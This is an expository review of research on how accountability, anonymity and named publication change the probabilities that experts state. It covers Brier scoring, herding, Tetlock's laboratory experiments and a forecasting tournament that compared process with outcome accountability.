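# How accountability, anonymity and public attribution change the probabilities experts state

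## Why a stated probability can differ from the one an expert holds

Experts in many fields state their uncertainty as a number. A weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, an economist gives a one-in-five chance of recession, and an intelligence analyst may put a probability on a coup. Experts usually know who will see the number and whether anyone will ask them to defend it, and knowing this can change both how hard they think and what they write down. The stated probability can therefore differ from the one they hold, though people who use these numbers tend to read them as reports of belief. Research on accountability, anonymity and attribution (publishing a probability with its author's name) tries to measure both effects.

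An expert's stated probability is the one they report, which may differ from the held probability, the one they believe. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) called agreement between the two "consistency" and distinguished it from "quality", the agreement between forecasts and events. Someone who sincerely reports a foolish belief has consistency without quality. A timid forecaster who reports the consensus instead of an eccentric belief loses consistency but may gain quality. A track record therefore cannot, on its own, show whether a forecaster was candid, and for some questions, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe, there is no track record.

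### Answering to someone

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone, or answer for how it turns out. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) divide it into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Each part can vary separately. For example, an analyst might answer to a superior whose opinion everyone in the building knows or to a stranger, and either might tolerate dissent or punish it. Recommending "more accountability" is therefore vague, and the results of accountability are mixed. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) sets out to explain why accountability reduces bias in some conditions, has no effect in others and sometimes makes matters worse.

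Experts can be held accountable for their process or for their outcomes. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe pure process accountability as judging people on their efforts with minimal regard for results, and pure outcome accountability as judging results with minimal regard for method. Suppose an analyst gives a coup a 20% chance and the coup happens. Under process accountability, a reviewer asks how she weighed her sources and whether she considered other explanations. Under outcome accountability, the reviewer compares the 20% with what happened and gives her a poor score, ideally alongside her scores on many other questions. Most organisations use a mixture of the two.

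Defenders of process accountability point out that chance decides many outcomes. They argue that punishing people for bad luck will lead some to stay close to the consensus, believing that they can't all be fired, and others to insist that they were right but early. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that process rules become empty routines, with analysts putting their effort into looking rigorous. Both sides have a point, and people can game both kinds of accountability. Tetlock and Mellers imagine managers who raise their accuracy scores by adding easy questions, or who reclassify a miss as "almost right".

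Experts may also state a probability that differs from the one they hold when some errors bring more blame than others. If a missed attack ends careers and a false alarm leads only to an awkward meeting, an analyst who believes 10% has a reason to say 30%. Tetlock and Mellers call the resulting excuse the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. They also explain that such pressure does not improve forecasting unless it changes how the analyst gathers or weighs evidence. An analyst who merely lowers her threshold for calling a country a nuclear proliferator will catch more real proliferators but also accuse more innocent states.

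### Who can connect a name to a number

Anonymity comes in degrees, and the degrees differ in who can match an answer to a person.

| Arrangement | Who can make the match | Pressure it removes | Pressure that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full anonymity | Nobody | Personal praise or blame from any audience | The respondent's own standards |
| Peer anonymity | The organiser, and readers if the results carry names | Deference to senior colleagues, embarrassment at dissenting in front of the panel | The organiser's opinion, and public reaction if names appear |
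| Public anonymity | The organiser, and colleagues if they saw the answers | Reactions from the press, clients and political opponents | Colleagues' reactions |
| Names listed but not linked to answers | The organiser, and colleagues if they saw the answers | Being quoted for a particular number | Association with the panel's overall result |
| Full attribution | Everyone | None | All of the above |

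Peer anonymity and public anonymity can occur separately. Members of a committee that argues face to face and publishes only its average have public anonymity without peer anonymity. Panellists who answer alone, see one another's unsigned numbers and later sign a published table are anonymous to their peers until the table is published, but their answers are not anonymous to the public.

Surveys differ in how fully they conceal who gave each answer. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment on political attitudes that tried to give one group of students full anonymity. The students were promised that their answers were "not traceable to you personally", labelled their pages with a five-digit number of their own choosing, and were told that researchers at another institution would do the analysis. The Survey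 of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters, gives weaker protection. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each release lists recent contributors by name and affiliation but identifies individual projections only by confidential ID numbers. The word "anonymous" alone does not tell a respondent which arrangement applies. MPP (2025) promises participants in a survey of financial markets that their answers are "strictly anonymous", but also asks for an email address to prevent duplicates and send out results.

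Experts may not state the forecast they believe even when a survey's organiser keeps a promise of anonymity. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, report that contributors to the Philadelphia survey also take part in surveys that publish their names, and submit the same forecast to both for convenience. A forecaster who has adjusted a number to suit clients then gives that same number in the anonymous survey.

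Full anonymity removes everyone a forecaster might want to impress with careful work, so it could make answers less considered as well as more candid. A study that records only the final number may be unable to separate these two effects.

### The Brier score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that scoring systems tempted weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He proposed a score that would remove the temptation.

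For a single event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.70 scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.70)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as these.

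Now take an economist who holds a probability of 0.40 that a recession will begin this year, and who wants the best score she can expect. If she reports 0.40, she expects a 40% chance of scoring 0.36 and a 60% chance of scoring 0.16, which averages 0.24. If she reports 0.10 to avoid looking alarmist, the average by her own lights is 0.33. Reporting 0.50 gives 0.25. For any held probability p and report r, the expected score works out as

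(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term measures how uncertain she is about the event, and her report doesn't change it. The first term is zero only when r equals p, so her best report is her actual belief. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. In Gneiting and Raftery's (2004) general definition, a forecaster who believes a distribution expects a better score from issuing that distribution than from issuing any other.

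The score also rewards knowledge. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Someone who knew only the overall frequency of rain would have done best by saying 0.30 every time, for a worse score of 0.42. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often it rained, but they would not have shown which days were more likely to be rainy.

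An informative forecaster can also be poorly calibrated. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained after only half of those between 80% and 100%, and after 7% of those below 20%. The forecasts distinguished wet periods from dry ones, but the highest probabilities were too high. These figures don't show whether the forecasters believed their high numbers or inflated them to be safe.

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only for forecasters who care solely about their expected score. A prize for only the best forecaster in a large field undermines this incentive, because an extreme forecast can improve the chance of finishing first even as it worsens the average score. Scoring also has to wait for the outcome, so a forecast about an event decades away will affect the forecaster's reputation long before it can be scored.

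### Adding a price for disagreement

Reputational herding means moving a stated forecast towards the consensus to protect one's standing. Anti-herding means moving it away from the consensus to stand out. A small extension of the Brier calculation covers both. Let c be the consensus, and suppose the forecaster picks the report r that minimises

(r − p)² + k(r − c)².

The first term is the part of the expected Brier score that she controls. The second is a reputational charge for distance from the consensus, and k sets its size relative to accuracy. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives (r − p) + k(r − c) = 0, and therefore

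r = (p + kc) / (1 + k).

This is a true minimum as long as k is greater than −1. With k = 0 she reports her belief.

Suppose the economist holds 0.40 and the consensus in her profession is 0.10. If k = 1, squared distance from the consensus is penalized as heavily as squared distance from her own belief, and she reports (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. This halves her distance from the consensus, while by her own reckoning her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.24 to about 0.26. If k = −0.25, disagreement is rewarded, and she reports (0.40 − 0.025) / 0.75 = 0.50.

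These values of k are illustrative rather than estimated. The example also holds the consensus fixed, but in a real profession the consensus is made up of other people's reports, which they may have shaded too. Formal models of reputation, including one by Gemmi and Valchev with the same quadratic form, have to solve for everyone's reports together.

Even so, the toy version shows why a published number is hard to interpret. If an expert states 0.25 against a consensus of 0.10, the implied belief is 0.40 if k = 1, 0.25 if k = 0, and about 0.21 if k = −0.25, and a reader cannot tell from the report alone which is correct. Researchers have to vary the reporting conditions and see whether the stated probabilities change, preferably by assigning people to conditions at random. If they instead compare people who chose to speak publicly with people who answered an anonymous survey, the two groups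 may already have held different beliefs.

The example also shows that a forecast's extremity, meaning how close it is to 0 or 1, is different from its distance from the consensus. When the economist herded from 0.40 to 0.25, her forecast became more extreme because the other forecasters were confident that no recession was coming. Standing out took her to 0.50, the least extreme probability possible. Had the consensus been 0.50 and her belief 0.80, herding would have made her forecast less extreme. A finding that named experts give more moderate probabilities therefore does not by itself show that they herd.

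### Two reasons to move towards other people

The economist might also report 0.25 because she believes it. She learns that ten capable colleagues say 0.10, concludes that they probably know something she does not, and revises p itself, so her honest report changes too.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences Upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) supplied the standard terms for this difference. Normative influence is pressure to conform to other people's expectations, typically to win approval or escape ridicule. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, but a person can repeat a group's answer without believing it, or learn from an opponent without wanting to agree.

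In their experiment, students matched the length of a line with one of three others. On 24 of 36 trials, the other participants appeared to agree on an answer that was plainly wrong. Students who sat face to face with these confederates and spoke their answers aloud went along with the error 7.08 times on average, compared with 5.92 times for students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. Anonymity therefore reduced conformity, but much of it remained. Part of what remained may have come from students treating the others' answers as evidence. However, some students had not understood that the others could not identify them, so the experiment probably understates the effect of real anonymity.

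When Deutsch and Gerard kept the partitions but offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, the average number of errors rose to 12.47. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition said, without prompting, that they felt an obligation to the group. Hiding who gave which answer had not removed the influence of belonging to a group. A panel that circulates unsigned answers should therefore expect some convergence for good reasons and perhaps some for bad ones. Convergence alone is weak evidence of which reasons produced it.

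### Effort, extremity and revision

A change in reporting conditions may affect how much experts conform, how much effort they put into a judgment, how extreme their numbers are, and how readily they revise a number they have already given.

How much effort people put into a judgment depends largely on what they know about their audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger predicted that people who know the audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, will save effort by shifting towards those views. People who do not know the audience's views cannot do this, and start to anticipate objections from several directions, which the psychologists call pre-emptive self-criticism. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In his account, accountability helps when people respect the audience, do not know its views,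 and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Experts who think longer about a question often find reasons on the other side, which may lead them to lower an overconfident 0.95 to 0.80. They can also state 0.80 without any extra thought, simply to give an answer that no audience will find outrageous. Tetlock and colleagues raised this second possibility about their own design, and they examined the reasoning that students wrote down as well as the positions they took. For events that resolve, probabilities can also be checked for accuracy over many questions. Better thinking should improve accuracy, while moving every estimate towards the middle helps only people who were overconfident to begin with.

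In Tetlock and colleagues' account, people who must answer for a view they have already committed to spend most of their mental effort defending it. Even a small commitment can have a strong effect. In Deutsch and Gerard's face-to-face groups, students who wrote down and signed their own answers before hearing the group's made an average of 2.52 conforming errors, against 7.08 for those who had written nothing. Holding firm was correct there because the group was wrong, but it is risky for a forecaster whenever the news changes. An economist who publishes a probability of 0.40 in January and sees reassuring data in March may privately lower her estimate to 0.15 but state 0.30 to avoid an embarrassing reversal. Or she may defend the January number so hard that even her private estimate never falls to 0.15.

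## Laboratory experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments

Much of the evidence on accountability comes from experiments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators ran in the 1980s, mostly with university students. In the basic design, everyone reads the same material and gives an opinion or a prediction. The experimenters tell some people, chosen at random, that they will have to explain their answers to someone afterwards, and promise the others that their answers will be anonymous. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the instructions.

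Few of these experiments asked for probabilities. People gave political opinions or made predictions on a numerical scale, and several of the main results concern the reasoning they wrote down. Trained coders scored that reasoning from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which does not depend on the side the writer takes. Someone who only calls capital punishment barbaric scores 1. Someone who describes being torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scores 3. A 5 requires some explanation of how the competing considerations relate to each other.

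### Known and unknown audiences

In one of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, some people expected to answer to a person with known liberal or conservative views, and others to a person whose views they did not know. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, people who knew the audience's views shifted their stated positions towards those views, and their reasoning became no more complex. People who did not know the audience's views kept their positions but reasoned in more complex ways, apparently trying to anticipate what a critic might say.

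Another 1983 experiment used the evidence from a murder trial. People who read evidence in sequence often give too much weight to what they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that accountability eliminated this effect and improved people's recall of the evidence. According to Psych Safety, people read the evidence more open-mindedly only when they knew beforehand that they would have to justify a verdict.

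### Predicting how strangers answered a personality test

In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real test-takers had answered 16 items from a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. One group expected to stay anonymous. A second group learned before seeing any answers that they would have to justify their predictions. A third group learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers.

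Participants who knew in advance that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions of the test-takers and predicted their answers more accurately than both the anonymous group and the group that learned late. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. This experiment gives the best reason in the series to think that an expert who expects questions will state a better probability, because the predictions could be checked against right answers.

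Accountability probably did not help just by making people care more about the task. Tetlock and colleagues point out that making a judgment more important had increased overconfidence in other research, whereas accountability reduced it here.

### Thinking before and after taking a position

The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues tested the effects of both the audience's views and prior commitment to a position. The 325 participants gave their views on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. One group answered anonymously, and three groups expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Of these three, one knew nothing about the other person's views, one expected a consistent liberal and one expected a consistent conservative. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts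 before marking their positions on a scale, and half did so afterwards.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position marked first | Position, thoughts written first | Position, position marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

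Both scales run from 1 to 7, and higher position scores are more liberal. Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, expecting an audience with unknown views raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05. The test statistic implies a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a few sentences of instructions. Participants who knew the audience's views shifted their positions towards those views instead, by about 0.7 points for a liberal audience and 0.4 for a conservative one.

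When participants marked their position before writing down their thoughts, the effect on complexity reversed, and accountable participants wrote simpler, more one-sided thoughts than anonymous ones. Anonymous participants reasoned about equally well in either order, so it took both a commitment and an audience to make people defensive. The accountable participants had known from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but this early warning did not help once they had committed themselves on paper. An expert is in roughly the same position if she publishes a forecast soon after learning that she will have to defend it.

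The shift toward the audience's position appeared only among participants who wrote their thoughts first, although the psychologists had expected people to conform to a known audience more or less automatically. Participants seem to have reached that position by imagining how someone who held it would argue, and some may have been partly persuaded. When the psychologists adjusted for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written, the shift shrank but did not disappear.

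Accountable participants felt more nervous than the others, averaging 4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale, but they also reported having more fun.

### How accountability magnified the dilution effect

More careful thought can also make a prediction worse. Most people who know only that a student studies 31 hours a week predict that he gets high grades. If they also hear that he plays tennis and describes himself as cheerful, they predict grades closer to the average, although neither fact is evidence of average grades. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

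Tetlock and Boettger tested whether accountability would reduce or increase the dilution effect, the tendency of irrelevant facts to make predictions less extreme. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade point average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and to rate how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Some participants received only the relevant facts. Others also received facts that at least 80% of raters in a pretest had judged useless for the prediction, or further relevant facts that either reinforced or contradicted the original ones. Accountable participants learned before reading anything that researchers would tape an interview with them about the information they had used.

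The table shows how far, on average, each group's predictions were from the midpoint that participants were told to use if they knew nothing helpful. That midpoint was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point likelihood scale for David.

| Information received | Robert, anonymous | Robert, accountable | David, anonymous | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
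| Plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Plus reinforcing facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the extremity of anonymous participants' predictions about Robert by a little under half, and that of accountable participants' predictions by more than four-fifths. The pattern for David was much the same. The written thoughts show how this happened. People who expected an interview had worked hard to find a use for every fact they were given. One participant decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality and therefore of poor grades, while another took his occasional tennis as evidence of energy and therefore of good grades.

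Tetlock and Boettger offer a more charitable reading. People rarely mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a participant could reasonably assume that the experimenters had included the detail about tennis for a reason. Expecting an interview about which information they used would strengthen that assumption. On this reading, the participants' error was more about the experimenters' intentions than about Robert. The concern applies to expert forecasting under either explanation, because briefing packs are full of details that someone thought worth including, and an analyst who must defend her estimate may feel obliged to use them all.

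### Answering for the method or for the result

In Tetlock's experiments, the accountable participants expected to explain their views, but nobody was going to grade their accuracy. Later researchers compared this kind of accountability, called process accountability, with outcome accountability.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*, ran experiments in which people judged likelihoods in questions about other people's attitudes. According to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, process accountability did not improve overall accuracy. It improved calibration in the first experiment and discrimination, which is giving higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that turn out to be false, in the second.

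An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to one set of statements, of which 70% are true, and 0.1 to an equally large set, of which 30% are true. For statements given probability f, of which a share o are true, the average Brier score is

(f − o)² + o(1 − o),

which comes to 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25 for each set. If she becomes less confident and says 0.7 and 0.3, the first term vanishes and her score improves to 0.21. She is now perfectly calibrated, but she knows no more about which statements are true than she did before. If instead she keeps saying 0.9 and 0.1 but sorts the statements better, so that 90% of the first set and 10% of the second are true, her score improves to 0.09.

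Moving every probability towards the middle by the same rule can improve an overconfident judge's calibration, but improving her discrimination requires better use of the evidence. The second experiment's result is therefore more encouraging, though neither gain was large enough to detect in overall accuracy.

In Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's research, people accountable for process were more consistent and better calibrated than people accountable for outcomes, according to *Contingencies*, De Langhe's dissertation on learning and judgment. Hoffmann and colleagues note that those accountable for process also considered irrelevant information more often, which fits the dilution result.

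De Langhe also describes an older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen that suggests one way outcome accountability does harm. Participants looked at a student's grades in three courses and guessed whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a rule based on the number of A grades and told them it would be right 70% of the time. Participants whom the researchers evaluated and paid for accuracy departed from the rule more often than the others, perhaps hoping to beat 70%, and did worse.

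In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task, although the literature until then had seemed to favour it almost everywhere. In their first study, 131 undergraduates predicted how popular mobile phones that differed in colour, shape and number of buttons would be with elderly customers, and received feedback after each prediction. Half the participants expected to be evaluated on their strategy and to have to justify it in an interview, and half expected to be evaluated only on their accuracy.

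For some participants, each feature affected popularity separately, so a wide shape, for example, always had the same effect. The researchers call this an elemental task, and people can solve it by analysing the features one at a time. Other participants faced a configural task, in which only combinations of features mattered. Comparing the sales of red and blue phones doesn't help in that task, because the effect of colour depends on the shape and the buttons. Remembering how similar phones sold works better.

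Across three studies, process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks, where each feature contributes separately, but not in configural tasks, where the features interact. De Langhe and colleagues' explanation is that having to justify a method encourages people to analyse features separately but does not improve their memory of whole cases. If they are right, having to defend a method will help analysts most when they can break a question into parts that add up. It will help less when the answer depends on how the parts interact, as it probably does for many questions about wars and financial crises.

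Every group in their first study was held accountable, so its results cannot show whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability hurt. Hoffmann and colleagues later ran two experiments that included a group that did not have to justify anything. In each of 250 practice rounds, participants estimated how toxic a bug was from features such as the length of its legs and wings. In 20 of those rounds, chosen at random, one group had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

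In the first experiment, with 144 people and a configural task, the average error in a final test was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 50 for those who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for those who had not. In the second, with 110 people and an elemental task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Neither difference is convincing evidence that justification harms accuracy, but the second experiment is fairly strong evidence that it does not help, because the test results were about eleven times as probable if justification did not help as if it did. Justification did not change people's strategies, and those who gave better explanations were no more accurate. It lowered confidence slightly, but only on rounds where people had just explained themselves.

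Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may have worsened judgment in the earlier comparisons. They also admit that 20 explanations in 250 rounds may have been too few to motivate anyone, and that paying all participants for accuracy was itself a mild form of outcome accountability.

### The conditions for self-critical thought

In a 1999 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical, effortful thought when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know what the audience thinks. The other conditions are that the audience cares about accuracy, cares more about the reasoning than about any particular conclusion, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask about their judgments.

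The experiments support the condition about timing best. In both the murder-trial and the personality experiments, the experimenters varied when people learned that they would have to justify their judgments, and early notice mattered. In the political-attitudes experiment, early notice was not enough if people committed themselves to a view before thinking about it.

The evidence on audiences with unknown views is nearly as good, with one complication. Participants who expected a conservative partner listed as even a mix of liberal and conservative points as participants who knew nothing about their partner, though their complexity scores were lower. Most participants were liberals, so a conservative partner was an opponent whose objections they could foresee. Expecting a known critic may therefore provoke some of the same self-criticism as expecting a stranger. An audience known to be friendly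 or powerful seems less likely to do so, and people who vote publicly in front of a chairman with well-known opinions face such an audience.

Support for the condition about the audience's interest in reasoning comes mainly from comparisons with outcome accountability, so Hoffmann and colleagues' objection applies to it. The remaining conditions are plausible, but these experiments did not test them. None compared a well-informed audience with an ignorant one, or a questioner who had a legitimate reason to ask with one who was just nosy.

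Self-critical thought also does not always improve judgment. Tetlock and Boettger's participants knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgments to researchers whose opinions of Robert they did not know. They thought in more complex ways, but they also let irrelevant information about his tennis affect their estimate of his grades.

### Changed thinking or changed answers

Accountability might make people more careful about what they write without changing how they think. The complexity scores don't rule this out, because they are based on written thoughts, and coders could give a 2 instead of a 1 for qualifiers and admissions of uncertainty. Someone who hedged to look judicious could therefore score higher without having considered anything new.

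The timing results suggest that accountability changed how people read the evidence, not only what they were willing to say. In the personality experiment, some participants learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments, and others learned afterward. Both groups had the same reason to look careful, so they should have given similar answers if accountability affected only what they were willing to say. Instead, the group told beforehand did better. The improvements in accuracy and in recall of the trial evidence also support this interpretation, because cautious phrasing does not help people remember more testimony.

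Tetlock and Boettger also tested whether accountable people simply avoid extreme answers, whatever the evidence. Accountable participants were as extreme as anonymous ones when they had only relevant facts, and more extreme when they also had reinforcing facts. They were more moderate only when the extra facts were irrelevant or contradictory. This is good evidence against a general tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale, at least where the only audience is a researcher with a tape recorder. It is weaker evidence that complex thinking caused the dilution. Adjusting for complexity reduced the correlation between accountability and extremity from −0.36 to −0.21 for Robert and from −0.35 to −0.23 for David, which left much of the relationship unexplained.

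People also change what they say. Their judgments still shifted towards the views of a known audience after adjustment for the thoughts they had written down. The remaining shift may be diplomacy, although a few lines of notes are an imperfect record of what someone was thinking.

### Later findings and the limits of the laboratory

Later research gives more support to the claim that accountability affects confidence than to the claim that it improves accuracy. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions and found that accountability improved how well their confidence matched their performance under some task conditions, but was unrelated to accuracy. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's first experiment and Hoffmann and colleagues' two experiments showed roughly the same pattern. Tetlock and Kim's gain in accuracy now looks like the exception, and asking forecasters to justify themselves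 will probably make them less confident before it makes them more accurate.

*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* reports that when people learned to predict from several clues, process accountability led them to conform too much to a prescribed rule, while outcome accountability led them to deviate from it too much. Which error does more harm depends partly on how good the rule is and partly on how unpredictable the outcome is.

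Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, reviewed 57 empirical studies of accountability in organisations published since 1998 and found mixed results, with benefits and harms often depending on other features of the situation. They also stressed that accountability works through what people perceive, so a formal duty to explain may do little if nobody feels it. In a later dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga still treated it as an open question whether the differences between process and outcome accountability are robust.

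Most of the participants in these experiments were students with no professional reputation to protect. They answered to strangers they might never meet again, on questions where nobody would hold an error against them. An economist with clients has stronger reasons both to think hard and to please. One experiment with professionals suggests that the desire to please can prevail. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which staff from several agencies took part. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The researchers concluded that the effects differed considerably from those in the laboratory.

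A single session also cannot show how people revise a number after the news changes, or what happens when they justify forecasts month after month. They might develop better habits, or they might learn which explanations satisfy the reviewer and reuse them. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), which tested process and outcome accountability in a forecasting tournament, adds that most earlier tasks were stable, with little randomness between a choice and its result. A student who works out why wide phones sell can keep relying on that explanation, but an analyst who has worked out why one government fell may find that the next one falls for a different reason.

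## A forecasting tournament that scored people on method or on accuracy

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, describes a ten-month tournament experiment in which nobody knew the right answers when the forecasters gave their probabilities. Laboratory studies had tended to favour process accountability, and the researchers wanted to know whether it would still look better once people had time to learn from their mistakes.

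The experiment was part of a contest between research teams that had been sponsored for several years by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a certain date or whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They answered each question with a probability, which they could explain in writing and change until the question closed. Nearly all had university degrees, and most were men.

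People completed 90 minutes of online training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. The researchers told outcome-accountable forecasters that only accuracy counted. These forecasters received a Brier score each time one of their questions resolved, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked. The researchers told process-accountable forecasters that they would be judged on their method and that bad luck could not hurt their score. These forecasters learned how questions had turned out, but got their Brier scores only after the season ended. Under hybrid accountability, method and accuracy counted equally, and forecasters received scores for both. About a third of each group worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of about 13 that could share forecasts and reasons. Accountability had similar effects in both settings, so the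 researchers analysed individuals and teams together.

### How the process score worked

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from behaviour. The researchers chose four habits that were associated with accurate forecasting in three earlier years of tournament data: updating forecasts often, including links in written reasons, clicking on news stories, and writing comments that the forecaster marked as "key". For team members, the score also included some extra measures, such as the up-votes they gave to teammates. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers had built this half of the score, but not which habits counted.

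The other half came from forecasters elsewhere in the tournament who were not competing with the people they rated. About eleven of them rated each key comment from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well it applied the training, which included checking how often similar events had happened before. The raters saw neither the writer's name nor the probability, so a forecaster had little to gain from shading her number towards what a rater might believe. Process accountability here was closer to answering to a stranger than to a boss with known opinions.

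One weakness is that habits associated with accuracy don't necessarily cause it. Someone who reads a lot of news because she finds a question fascinating may forecast well for reasons other than the reading, so getting other people to click on more articles might not improve their forecasts.

The process group may also have received a confusing message. The paper's online *Appendix* reproduces a feedback letter whose opening sentence tells process-accountable forecasters that they will be judged on "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)". The rest of the letter is about process scores, so this may be a copying error. If the researchers sent the letter in that form, it blurred the contrast they were testing.

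### Who forecast better

Every day, the researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the average on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The last column of the table converts each score into a probability. Someone who assigned that probability to the right answer on every two-option question would earn the same score.

| Group | Brier score of averaged forecasts | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
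|---|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process accountability | 0.330 | 59% |
| Outcome accountability, no training | 0.269 | 63% |

The process group's score was about a fifth worse than the outcome group's. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference in treatment probably caused the gap, although more people dropped out of the process group. The process group kept 78% of those working alone and 81% of those in teams, while the outcome group kept 86% and 85%.

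The difference was smaller for individual forecasters. Those held accountable for process did worse by 0.018, about twice the standard error, and on a second measure of accuracy the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Groups can differ more than their members do because the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If two groups have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more will have the more accurate average. Process accountability may therefore have made people's forecasts more alike, which would fit the researchers' expectation that it encourages people to rely on standard practice. This is conjecture because Chang and colleagues do not report how much the members of each group disagreed, and their two analyses weight the forecasts differently.

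The gap between the process and outcome groups also grew over time. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. For the averaged forecasts, the outcome group's lead grew mostly while a question was open, by 0.042 between the question's first day and its last, compared with only 0.012 between early and late questions. The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, by sparing people elementary mistakes, and outcome accountability to do better later, as people learned what worked. The results support the second prediction much better than the first.

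The outcome group may have become more extreme as well as more accurate. Its lead over the process group grew by 0.104 between early and late questions on the second measure, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, compared with 0.012 on the first. Plain distance is not a proper score, because forecasters can improve their expected result by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects an average distance of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but 0.30 if she reports 1. The lead's faster growth on this measure therefore suggests that the outcome group's average forecast was moving closer to 0 or 1. The group's Brier scores also varied more from question to question, as they would if its forecasts were more extreme.

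### Whether a better process regime would have won

The process group's lower accuracy is odd, because use of the recommended methods was associated with higher accuracy. Forecasters could tick which training concepts they had used. According to the *Appendix*, those who ticked more were more accurate, and this association was about equally strong under all three kinds of accountability. After adjustment for the concepts ticked, process-accountable forecasters were still about a tenth of a standard deviation less accurate than outcome-accountable forecasters.

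The last row of the table suggests a possible explanation, because outcome-accountable forecasters without training did as well as those with it. Chang and colleagues point out that the training had improved accuracy in earlier years, but if it added nothing to the averaged forecasts that season, holding people accountable for following it was unlikely to add much either.

The main objection, which Chang and colleagues raise themselves, is that they had one chance to design each regime. A defender of process accountability can always say that the guidelines were vague, wrong, burdensome or badly suited to the task, or that the feedback came too slowly. Outcome accountability had the advantage of being simple and quick. Chang and colleagues suggest that personal feedback on each guideline might have helped the process group.

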